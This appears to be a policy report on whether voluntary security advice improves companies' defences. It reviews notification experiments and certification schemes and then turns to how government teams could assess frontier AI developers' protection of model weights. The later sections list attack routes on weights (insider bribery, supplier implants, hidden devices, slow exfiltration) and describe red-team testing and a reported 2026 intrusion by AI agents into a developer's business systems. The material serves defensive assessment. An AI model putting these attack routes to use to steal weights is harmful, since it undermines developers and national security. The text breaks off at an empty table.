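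A factory that installs more efficient lighting can see the saving on its next electricity bill, but a company that puts up a fence can't tell when the fence prevented a break-in or how much money that saved.

Suppose a new fence for a data centre would cost $50,000, and a break-in would cost the company $500,000. The value of the fence depends on how likely a break-in is, which the security manager can only guess.

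| Yearly chance of a break-in, old fence | New fence | Average saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $50,000 | 1 year |
| 4% | 2% | $10,000 | 5 years |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | $1,000 | 50 years |

The fence is an excellent investment if the top row applies and a waste of money if the bottom row does. The manager learns from the survey that the fence would add 1.8 points to the site's index, but not which row applies. A finance director has no way to compare 1.8 points with $50,000.

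Experience also doesn't help a company much in judging whether the advice is worth following. In the middle row, a company that refuses to buy the fence still has a 96 percent chance of a year without a break-in, so a manager who turned the advice down will usually seem to have been right. When weighing the advice, the company may also leave out harm to others, such as patients whose hospital keeps its records at the data centre.

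Companies are easier to persuade to take security advice when it brings in money. A firm that expects a security review to win it a customer, as Intanify says its British review did, can weigh the income from that contract against the cost.

### The advice that companies follow

One adviser told GAO that "there is no requirement for the owner/operator to take action". The adviser said some owners saw great value in security upgrades, while others were put off by the cost. A site representative told GAO that management treated security as a top concern until budget time.

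Companies seem most likely to follow advice that is cheap, quick and within one manager's budget. At the data centre, the IT manager could close the departed engineer's account in a few minutes without asking anyone. The finance director would have to provide money for the fence. Requiring every department to report departures on the same day would cost almost nothing, but several managers would have to agree to the rule and keep following it.

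The evidence for this pattern is stronger in energy than in security. The popularity of information sharing among surveyed sites fits it, as does the high repair rate among defence contractors that used NSA's automated tests, since many software flaws need only an update. But a six-month follow-up will always find more quick jobs finished than slow ones, so the DHS figures cannot show whether owners rejected the expensive advice or were still working on it.

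A frontier AI developer could easily pay for a fence, but the hardest advice for it to follow is probably whatever slows down research. Letting fewer employees copy the model weights might cost little money, but those who lost access would have to change how they work, and their managers might object. An adviser could start with changes that the head of security can approve alone, then ask the board to set a date for each of the larger ones. The adviser would also need to check on progress for longer than six months.

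## Whether voluntary advice improves security in comparative studies

A company that follows an adviser's recommendation might have made the same change anyway, so researchers measuring the effect of advice have to estimate what companies would have done without it. They usually do this with a control group of similar companies that get no advice.

An experiment at an internet provider shows how much a control group can matter. Some customers ran badly configured servers that criminals could use to flood other systems with traffic. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, found that 76 percent of customers warned by email fixed the problem. But more than half of those who got no warning also stopped being vulnerable, partly because many of the servers were online only briefly. The emails therefore made a difference for at most about a quarter of the customers who received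 them.

Even when advice causes a repair, the repair may not prevent a theft. Most of the studies below count repairs, because repairs are much easier to observe than prevented attacks.

### CISA's Performance Goals

CISA's January 2025 study of its Performance Goals covered the 7,791 organisations that had enrolled in its scanning service between August 2022 and August 2024. Over those two years, organisations repaired flaws faster and had fewer of the flaws that hackers are known to exploit, but the study had no control group.

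The goals may have helped, but software makers could also have made updates easier, and insurers could have demanded better security from their customers. The organisations were also getting regular scan reports, which could have prompted repairs even if nobody had read the goals. They had all volunteered for scanning, so the selection effect applies to them too.

The average number of flaws per company can also fall because more careful companies enrol. If 100 companies average ten flaws each and 100 companies with two flaws each then join, the average falls from ten to six without any company repairing a flaw.

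CISA's earlier analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, avoided this by following a fixed group of nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022. It found progress on two of the goals. This makes it more believable that individual organisations improved, but it doesn't show why. CISA could find out more by sending extra advice about one goal to a randomly chosen half of its enrolled organisations and comparing how quickly the two halves made repairs.

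### Ransomware warnings

CISA also warns organisations about particular devices that ransomware gangs could break into. CIO Dive reports that the agency sent 1,754 of these warnings to critical infrastructure organisations in 2023. In 852 cases, or 49 percent, the owner later updated the device, protected it another way or took it offline.

This is a better measure than the share of owners who say they intend to act, because it counts what happened to each device. But without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 852 owners would have acted anyway. A company that installs updates every month would count as a success even if nobody there had opened the warning.

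A separate CISA programme warns organisations when criminals are already inside their network and preparing to lock or steal their data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency sent more than 1,200 of these alerts in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. By August 2025 the total had reached 4,300, and CISA estimated that the alerts had saved victims more than $9 billion.

That is a saving of about $2.1 million per alert. The estimate depends on how many attacks would have gone ahead, how much damage they would have done, and how many organisations acted in time. If half the criminals would have given up or failed anyway, the saving would be roughly half as large. Even so, these alerts probably do more good than general advice, because an intruder is already in the network and the owner usually does not know it.

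The programme also depended heavily on David Stern, the only CISA employee sending the alerts. He resigned in December 2025 after DHS ordered him to move to another agency or leave. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it doubted that a successor could take over his relationships with the researchers who supplied the tips.

### The British evaluation of Cyber Essentials

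Britain has tried harder than most countries to compare companies that use a government scheme with companies that don't. For DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held a Cyber Essentials certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. The certificate covers five basic controls:

- firewalls
- secure settings
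- limits on user accounts
- protection against malicious software
- prompt updates

Most certified organisations liked the scheme, and 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats. But organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security, and the evaluators suspected that they were overconfident. If so, confidence is a poor measure of security for both groups.

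The evaluators also asked certified organisations how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme. On a scale from 1 to 10, average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Taken literally, these answers mean the scheme changed little, but respondents may have overestimated how careful they would have been, and some gave examples of real changes. One large business said the certification process had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 unmonitored machines that were too old to keep using safely.

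The two groups were not very alike to begin with. Pye Tait weighted the answers to balance the organisations' size and location, but did not match the groups on how secure they had been before. It reached certified organisations mainly through the firms that had assessed them. It reached most of the others by telephone, and only 6 percent of those called took part.

Many of the certified organisations did not act entirely voluntarily either. Thirty-five percent said their main reason was that a contract required certification, and 17 percent said a customer required it. Only 16 percent mainly wanted to improve their security. A respondent from a business with fewer than ten employees told the evaluators that "the government approach of asking nicely is not working".

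#### Insurance claims

The most impressive figures for Cyber Essentials come from insurance claims. NCSC found that organisations with a certificate made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, gave a higher figure of 92 percent. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* quotes her as saying "we can now prove that it does" drive better security.

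The comparison has several strengths. It counts claims, which are events rather than opinions, and comparing customers with the same policy removes differences in what the insurance covers. The gap is also very large. If certification had no effect, the certified organisations would have been between five and 12 times less likely to claim even without it. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size, so the scheme probably prevents some claims.

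But it does not prove that certification caused most of the gap. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, less than 1 percent, held a certificate. A group that small could easily differ from the rest in ways insurers do not record, such as having a careful IT manager. The evaluation also doesn't give the number of claims behind the 80 percent, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap might be due to chance.

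Insurance claims are also very weak evidence of how much espionage occurs. A company claims when it notices a loss, and it may not notice that a spy has copied a file if everything still works. DSIT itself says that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

### Experiments that warn owners at random

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by deciding at random who gets a warning. They scan the internet for a particular fault, warn some of the owners and keep checking all the systems. If the groups are large enough, careful and careless owners will be spread evenly between them, so a difference in repair rates is probably due to the warning.

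Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tested email notifications in 2016 on more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They divided the sites into five equal groups and used a different type of recipient for each of four groups: standard addresses such as "webmaster", the registered owner, the hosting company, or an intermediary such as a national cyber response team. The fifth group was the control.

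The warnings had a statistically significant but very small effect. After a month, 74.5 percent of the sites were still open to attack. The main problem was delivery, as only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8 percent) reached someone who opened them. When the owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40 percent. Sites where the owner read the report and made a repair were therefore only about 2 percent of the total, which explains why the overall effect was so small.

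The researchers later corrected the repair rates for the individual groups, so the original paper does not reliably show which channel worked best. *Didn't You Hear Me?*, a follow-up by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues with more than 24,000 domains, started from the same problem, that warnings help some owners but leave the great majority of systems unrepaired.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, compared contacting network owners directly with going through national response teams, including the American government's US-CERT. They also varied the length and language of the message. Detailed messages sent directly to owners worked best. Even then, most owners did nothing, and many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem.

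These results may understate how effective government advisers could be. An adviser who has visited a data centre can telephone its security manager, whereas the researchers had to guess an email address. The 40 percent repair rate among owners who read the report may therefore be a better guide to what a known adviser could achieve, although people who open a security report are probably more careful than those who don't. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) found that researchers still had no agreed best practice for warning large numbers of owners.

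#### Letters and the threat of a fine

The largest effects come from an experiment with German websites. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned roughly 1.3 million German sites and found that 12.7 percent used Google Analytics without turning on a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses. A German court had ruled that leaving this setting off broke data protection law. The experiment included 4,754 of the affected sites, run by 4,594 owners.

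The owners received a letter or email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. The message described the problem as a privacy issue, a breach of the law, or a breach that could lead to a fine. The table shows how many owners had fixed the problem after about five weeks, before any reminders.

| What the owner received | Share that fixed the problem | Margin of error, in percentage points |
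|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2.4 |
| An email | 34% | 2.6 |
| A letter | 44% | 1.9 |
| A message from the computer science group | 39% | 2.7 |
| A message from a citizen | 40% | 2.7 |
| A message from the law group | 45% | 2.8 |
| A warning about privacy | 30% | 2.6 |
| A warning about the law | 43% | 2.8 |
| A warning about the law and fines | 50% | 2.8 |

After two months and one reminder, 56.6 percent of the owners who got a message had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2 percent of the control group. Letters from the law group had the highest rate, 76.3 percent. However, the researchers mistakenly mentioned fines in all the law group's reminder letters, so the five-week results are more reliable.

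Most of the repairs also lasted. Seven months later, only 3.5 percent of the sites that had been fixed had the problem again.

This problem was unusually easy to fix. Owners who checked their site with the researchers' online tool fixed it a median of 2.2 hours after their first check, and the fastest quarter took just over three minutes. Many fixed it by removing Google's statistics from their site. The problem was also a privacy setting that owners had a legal duty to correct, not a flaw that hackers could exploit. A company advised to rebuild its network would need far more time and money, and often no law would require the work.

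A later experiment, *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), tested letters on websites with actual security flaws. It also had a control group, and letters again did better than emails. Letters cost more to send, but they are harder to mistake for spam and do not depend on a working email address.

#### Whether an official sender helps

The German experiment suggests that a message's content matters more than its sender. Mentioning the law and fines raised the repair rate by about 20 percentage points compared with a warning about privacy. Changing the sender from the computer science group to the law group raised it by six points. The repair rate for the law group was not significantly higher than for the private citizen.

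Other experiments differ on how much the sender of a notification matters. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) found one study in which the sender made a considerable difference and three in which it made little.

There is less evidence on government senders. Li and colleagues got better results by writing directly to owners than by going through official response teams, but this comparison tests the message's route as much as the sender's authority. A response team may lack a good contact for the owner or have more urgent work.

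*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a fault that lets outsiders change the records that direct people to a website. The researchers contacted 168 national response teams and showed each one how its country compared with others. After three campaigns, owners had fixed 98 percent of the vulnerable domains and 54 percent of the vulnerable servers that held the records. The researchers compared these rates with those from earlier studies of different faults and owners, so it is unclear how much the official teams contributed to the success. About 2 percent of the teams replied that acting on the fault was outside their mandate.

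None of these experiments compared a warning from an intelligence agency or a protective security adviser with the same warning from somebody else. A company would plausibly take a call from MI5 more seriously than a letter from a university, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Newer trials and small firms

Newer experiments still mostly test warnings about technical faults. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes a trial in online advertising, where several companies may share responsibility for one fault. The researchers warned the control group only at the end. If companies in that group had been warned earlier, they might have contacted business partners in the other group, which would have invalidated the comparison.

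A company in the control group could suffer an attack that a warning might have prevented, and a government agency running such a study would face the same ethical problem. The researchers argued that delaying the control group's warnings was the least risky design that could still give a valid answer.

The problem is much smaller for services with a waiting list. CISA has had more requests for penetration tests than it can meet, so some companies have to wait regardless. If it chose the order at random, it could compare companies already tested with those still waiting, without increasing the average wait. Innovate UK could do the same with its subsidised reviews if more firms applied than it could fund.

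There seems to be no published trial of this kind for small firms that get a visit and general security advice. This gap is significant because Britain and Germany both spend public money on this service.

### Advice compared with compulsion

The experiment at the internet provider also tested a mild form of compulsion. The provider cut some customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the fault, although they could lift the restriction themselves. Of these customers, 87 percent fixed the fault, 11 percentage points more than the 76 percent among customers who were emailed. Many customers fixed it without any help.

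Workplace safety is a closer comparison to government advisers. In Washington State, the same agency inspects employers, with the power to penalise them, and offers voluntary consultations. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003), in *Workplace Health and Safety Regulations*, compared employers' injury claims before and after these visits. Among employers with a fixed site, such as a factory, claims fell by 22.5 percent at those that were inspected and by 7 percent at those that had no visit. Consultations had no clear effect on claims.

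This evidence for inspections is weaker than it looks because the agency did not choose employers at random. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve anyway. The researchers adjusted for earlier claims, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Consultations may also have an effect that the study did not detect, since employers who ask for one may already be safer than average and have less room to improve.

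*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) had a stronger design. California's safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. Both results were statistically significant, but the sample was too small for precise estimates. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

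The Californian study shows that inspections work better than leaving workplaces alone, but not that they work better than advice, because no group got an adviser's visit instead. Answering that question would take a trial with three groups, one with inspections, one with voluntary visits and one with neither.

#### Why injuries are easier to count

Injuries are easier to study than espionage because they are common, victims notice them, and employers and insurers keep records. A company may never learn that a spy has copied its files, and a spy who gives up at the fence may leave no trace. As with the German surveys, a company that follows good advice may also report more attacks because it notices more of them.

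Serious thefts are also rare, so a trial would need very many companies. Suppose 1 percent of companies discover a theft each year, and advice cuts that to 0.5 percent. With 500 companies in each group, there would be about five thefts a year without the advice and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect within a year, researchers would need about 4,700 companies in each group.

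There are far too few frontier AI developers for such a trial. An agency could instead measure something that happens more often, such as how long a red team takes to reach a chosen file before and after the company follows the advice. This would test whether the defences had become harder to get through, though it would not show how many spies the changes had stopped.

### Whether advice leads to expensive changes

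The experiments give good evidence that warning owners about a specific fault can get them to fix it, at least when the warning reaches them and the fix is easy.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether voluntary advice persuades companies to make expensive changes, such as redesigning a network, moving a research team to separate computers or rebuilding part of a data centre. The closest evidence is DSIT's evaluation, in which 76% of the certified organisations said they had gone beyond the five controls. Their examples included paying for penetration tests and investing in new infrastructure. These are self-reports, and the evaluators could not tell how many organisations would have spent the money anyway.

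A trial of advice that is expensive to follow would have to run for several years and record partial changes. A company that moves half of its sensitive files to a safer network has followed much of the advice, but a spy may need only one of the remaining files.

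## Whether government advisers can judge defences against theft of model weights

Model weights are probably what a spy would most want from a frontier AI developer. To judge the developer's defences, an adviser has to work out whether a particular attacker could copy the weights, which is much harder than recording what a fence is made of. No single agency seems to have all the skills for this.

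### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) proposed a common scale for defences against theft of model weights. It defined each level by the attacker that the defences should stop. The report was based on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login step and a record of who opens the weights |
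| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Software that stops even authorised staff from copying the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
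| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices, armed guards, and eight independent layers |

The same country could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. SL4 covers a leading state's standard operations, of which it can run more than 100 a year, and SL5 covers the handful to which it can give top priority. RAND also worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying that an SL4 system "can likely" stop its attackers but only that someone "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system would. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

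In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with developers' security engineers and government specialists, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would have developers keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only approved code can run and the connections are too slow to carry the weights out. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

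An adviser can use RAND's security levels to decide which attacker to consider, but RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a complete standard. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent assessors could therefore find the same facts about a developer and reach opposite conclusions.

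### Where an attacker could reach the weights

RAND counted 38 ways to attack, many of which do not involve hacking. The table sorts some of them by place.

| Place | Why it exposes the weights | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Thousands of chips hold and update the weights, and researchers need access | Use a researcher's stolen login to copy a saved version |
| Serving systems | The machines that answer customers hold a working copy | Exploit a flaw in the serving software |
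| Staff | Some employees can change the code that guards the weights | Bribe or threaten an engineer, or get a spy hired |
| Suppliers | Other firms provide software, parts and repairs | Hide malicious code in an update |
| Buildings | Offices and data centres contain machines with access | Break in, or leave a device behind |
| Hardware | Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them | Tamper with a chip, or read the faint signals it gives off |

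In an undated talk, *Security*, the SL5 draft's lead author said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND rules out keeping weights on laptops from SL2, its second-lowest level, upwards, so a developer that did this would fail SL2 however much it spent on its data centres.

In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used its model Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had limited the model to a group of 40 companies. Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, because the developer can cut off a user. But an assessment that covered only the developer's own systems would have missed this route.

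### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has two data centres and a model whose weights take up one terabyte. It says its defences meet SL4, which means they should stop most standard operations by state hackers. A government agency puts together a team to check the claim.

The assessors and the developer first agree which model, which attackers and which copies of the weights the verdict will cover. The developer might list six copies, and the assessors might then search its storage systems and find a seventh that a researcher made for debugging. One badly protected copy can make the protection around the others useless, so the list needs to be complete, and only a search like this is good evidence that it is.

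Next the assessors review the architecture and trace every path data could take out of the machines that hold the weights. The developer says that hardware limits the total outflow to 5 percent of the weights' size per year, a figure RAND suggests for SL4. For this model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying all the weights would take 20 years. A thief may not need all of that data, because a compressed copy may work almost as well as the original and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to two years or less. The developer would still have a good chance of noticing a theft that slow, provided the limit applies to every cable. The assessors measure the flow on the cables because the network may differ from its diagram.

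They also test each of the four layers of defence on its own, assuming that the attacker has already beaten the other three. RAND counts the whole system as failed if any single layer fails.

To test the controls on insiders, an assessor tries to copy the weights using an ordinary researcher's account. The developer requires two people to approve any change to the code that protects the weights, but the assessor finds an emergency option that lets one engineer skip the second approval. A spy would therefore need to recruit only one person.

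The developer's background checks are harder to judge. A company can confirm a candidate's identity and call former employers, but it cannot search intelligence records for links to a foreign service. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest that developers could send names to an agency and get back a pass or fail, as chemical plants once did to screen for terrorist ties. A pass would mean only that the agency knew of nothing against the person. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks can ever be good enough for SL5.

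To assess hardware and suppliers, the team lists every outside firm that can send an update, a part or a repair worker to the machines. It also takes apart 20 randomly chosen servers and compares their built-in software with trusted copies. The team may still be unable to answer part of the question. RAND calls for checks of the code inside all hardware at SL4, but describes network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. Thiergart and colleagues add that makers of commercial AI chips do not design their security features to withstand physical attacks, and that better features take years to develop.

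Specialists then search the offices and data centres for hidden microphones, altered cables and similar devices. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there, since the searchers may have missed something. The team therefore hides ten harmless devices and counts how many the developer's own monthly sweep finds.

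The covert test comes near the end. A red team tries to reach a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that it never handles the real ones. Only a few executives know about the test. If the team cannot get in after three months, it starts again from inside the network, as though one attack had worked. The useful results are how far the team gets, how long that takes and when the defenders notice.

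Finally, the developer makes repairs and the team tests them. Deleting the seventh copy and the emergency option takes an afternoon, but the assessors also investigate why nobody found them earlier. They repeat the attacks that worked and vary them, because a repair may block only the exact route described in the report. For SL4, RAND also recommends leaving software inside the protected system that keeps trying to send data out. The software could raise an alarm if a later change reopens a path.

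### Who could carry out each step

The table matches the steps to the bodies most likely to have the skills. These matches are inferences from the bodies' other work, since none of them seems to have published an assessment of this kind.

| Step | Skill and clearance | Likely source | What CISA's standard services cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Knowledge of how developers store models, and a clearance to read intelligence on likely attackers | Private firms, with NSA or NCSC | The penetration test covers only systems the company agrees to include |
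| Architecture | Experience with isolated networks and AI systems, mostly without a clearance | NSA, the nuclear laboratories, private firms | The penetration test covers some network paths |
| Insider controls | Counterintelligence, with a high clearance to search secret records | FBI, NPSA through MI5 | The site survey includes questions about background checks |
| Hardware and suppliers | Examining chips and built-in software, with a clearance to learn of known plots | NSA, perhaps the nuclear laboratories, a few private firms | The site survey records dependence on suppliers |
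| Physical search | Finding hidden devices, with a clearance to learn the newest spying methods | FBI, NPSA, private specialists | The site survey covers guards and barriers, without a search |
| Covert test | Months of expert hacking, with a high clearance to imitate secret methods | NSA and military red teams; CISA and private firms for less secret methods | The penetration test lasts two weeks and is not covert |
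| Repair and retest | The same as for the original step | The original team, preferably with a second one | CISA later asks what the company has fixed |

The imaginary developer would learn very little from a site survey about how well its weights are protected. The site could score well for its fence and guards even if a seventh copy of the weights were on a poorly protected server. CISA's penetration testers might find that server, but they would probably never open a chip or investigate an engineer.

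CISA's separate red-team exercises come closer to testing defences against theft of model weights. Mitch and colleagues report that CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency, while private red teams typically work for two to three months. But CISA has fewer people for this work than it used to, and its usual clients do not train AI models.

NSA looks like the strongest candidate for the network and hardware steps because it tracks foreign hackers and accredits the government's red teams. But it may have a lot to learn about AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Todd Young, would have NSA write guidance on protecting weights after its staff interview experts and visit developers' sites. It would also direct NSA to work with the national laboratories.

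The nuclear weapons laboratories have kept secrets on closed networks for decades. They also have some experience with AI models, since Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. But they don't usually inspect companies, and a laboratory that depends on a developer's models might hesitate to fail that developer. CSIS also warns that these partnerships give attackers more places to attack.

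In Britain, NPSA and NCSC would have to do the assessment together. Private firms can assemble a mixed team faster, often with former government hackers, but those people no longer see new intelligence.

### Why neither rivals nor failed break-ins settle the matter

The site survey's comparison with similar sites works fairly well for hotels, but not for the few frontier AI developers. If three developers scored 40, 50 and 60, and a score of 90 were needed to stop a state from stealing model weights, the best of them would look excellent on the dashboard but a state could still steal its weights.

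The comparison would also leak information, because with only three developers, each could use its own score and the dashboard's figures to calculate the other two scores. RAND's levels avoid both problems because they compare a developer with an attacker instead of with its rivals.

A covert test is better evidence, but mainly when the red team reaches the dummy file, which shows that the developer's claim is wrong. The claim may still be wrong if the team fails, because a team with a 50 percent chance of getting in each time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

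A real attacker may also have far greater resources. Ten testers working for eight months do less than seven person-years of work. The 1,000 experts in the SL5 draft, working for two years, would do 2,000 person-years, or about 300 times as much. They could buy the same equipment as the developer and practise on it, or wait for an employee to fall into debt.

A government red team might not use its best methods. RAND points out that attackers who use a secret flaw risk exposing it, and an intelligence agency would run the same risk by using one in a test. The agency would probably save its most valuable flaws for foreign targets, so the developer would face a weaker simulated state attack than the agency could mount.

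For similar reasons, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that defences work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, but a leak by someone who received a copy legitimately is different from a break-in. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

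### What developers claim, and what happened in 2026

Developers' published claims are more modest than the one in the example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard Anthropic applied in 2025, under which its measures should leave it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft, so its claim was roughly equivalent to SL3. The claim may have changed since.

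Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that both companies take the highest security level seriously, though the draft describes it as something developers still have to build.

#### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages.

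Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken its rules for outside researchers. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Cathedral's reply that it had followed research standards. Anthropic's published rules tell researchers to avoid accessing data and never to download or keep it.

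Anthropic also said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Both sides have an interest in their version, since a security start-up gains from finding a weakness at a famous company and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

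The case shows that Anthropic's business systems were easier to enter than a company in its position would want. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because it is unclear whether the agents tried to reach them. An assessor would want to know whether the separation between office systems and weights worked or was never tested. A patient attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, could also use the stolen salary records and private messages to choose which engineers to approach.

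#### The recording device at OpenAI

Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

A microphone could pick up research ideas or a discussion of how a company protects its model weights, though it cannot record a terabyte of weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some techniques that improve a model are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. The report proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. A developer could therefore pass a strict assessment of how it protects its weights and still lose much of what a rival state wants.

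If the accusation is true, the device came from someone with a valid pass, whom fences and guards would not have stopped. A search of the room might have found the device. This is one reason to treat the physical search and insider controls as parts of one assessment, even when different agencies carry them out.

### What the agencies know and what the developers know

An intelligence agency knows of attack methods that no private firm has reported, and it can imitate some of them in a covert test. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies cannot deal with state attackers without this kind of help.

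Developers know their own systems far better than government advisers do. An outsider might need weeks to learn where a training run saves its weights, and by then the engineers may have moved them. If a developer changes its systems every week, they will have changed about 25 times by the end of a six-month assessment. Developers can also pay skilled staff more than governments can, so the best person to review an AI cluster may already work for the company that owns it.

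Government advisers cannot judge these defences just by following existing standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's security measures with five sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including test attempts to smuggle the weights out and the use of four independent layers of defence. Assessors have to use their own judgment on these measures, and judging an AI system well requires experience of working on one.

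Developers may also refuse to let a government red team in. Mitch and colleagues list worries about trade secrets, customers' privacy, disruption and further government scrutiny. They suggest starting with an open exercise in which the government's attackers and the company's defenders work side by side. This would build trust and teach both groups, but it could not show whether the defenders would notice an unannounced attack.

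A developer should not be left to judge its own defences just because it knows the most about them. A security chief who has told the board that the weights are safe has a strong reason to agree with a favourable assessment. The SL5 draft does not fully solve this problem, because it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the company's secure buildings.

### What would make a verdict credible

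A mixed team of agency staff, private testers and the developer's engineers could probably judge a claim to meet SL3 fairly well. At SL4, the team could find many failures but could not rule out others. For SL5, nobody yet has a finished standard or a working example to compare a developer with.

A credible verdict would therefore be narrow. For the imaginary developer, it might read like this:

| Part of the verdict | Finding |
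|---|---|
| What it covers | Six copies of one model, as protected on March 1 |
| Attacker | Standard operations by a leading state |
| Network paths | Would probably hold, after two repairs |
| Staff | One engineer could have bypassed the controls until February; fixed and tested again |
| Chips | The assessors could not judge them |
| Expires | After six months, or when the developer moves the weights or changes how staff reach them |

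A single score would hide the row about chips, which may matter most. A state needs only one weakness to steal the weights, so the overall result should match the weakest row.

The assessors also have to be free to give bad news. They should not be applying for jobs at the developer, and the developer should be able to remove trade secrets, but not findings, from the report. If no developer ever failed such an assessment, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the results.

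Having two teams work separately would give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both had missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The first team found ten of the second team's 15, so it probably found about two-thirds of all the weaknesses. That puts the total at about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find, which are the ones a well-funded state would look for.

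The full report would have to stay secret because thieves could use it to plan an attack. The agency could still publish who did the work, how long they had, which attacker they imitated and which parts they could not examine. If a negative verdict rested on secret intelligence, the agency could show the evidence to a few of the developer's employees with security clearances, who could at least check whether the evidence described their systems correctly.

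## What governments offer frontier AI developers, and how voluntary it is

A developer that wanted such a verdict would first need an agency willing to give one. American agencies have started to offer frontier developers help with protecting their systems, but their more developed arrangements concern what the models can do. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack doesn't show whether a spy could copy its weights.

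| Arrangement | Subject | What the developer provides | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
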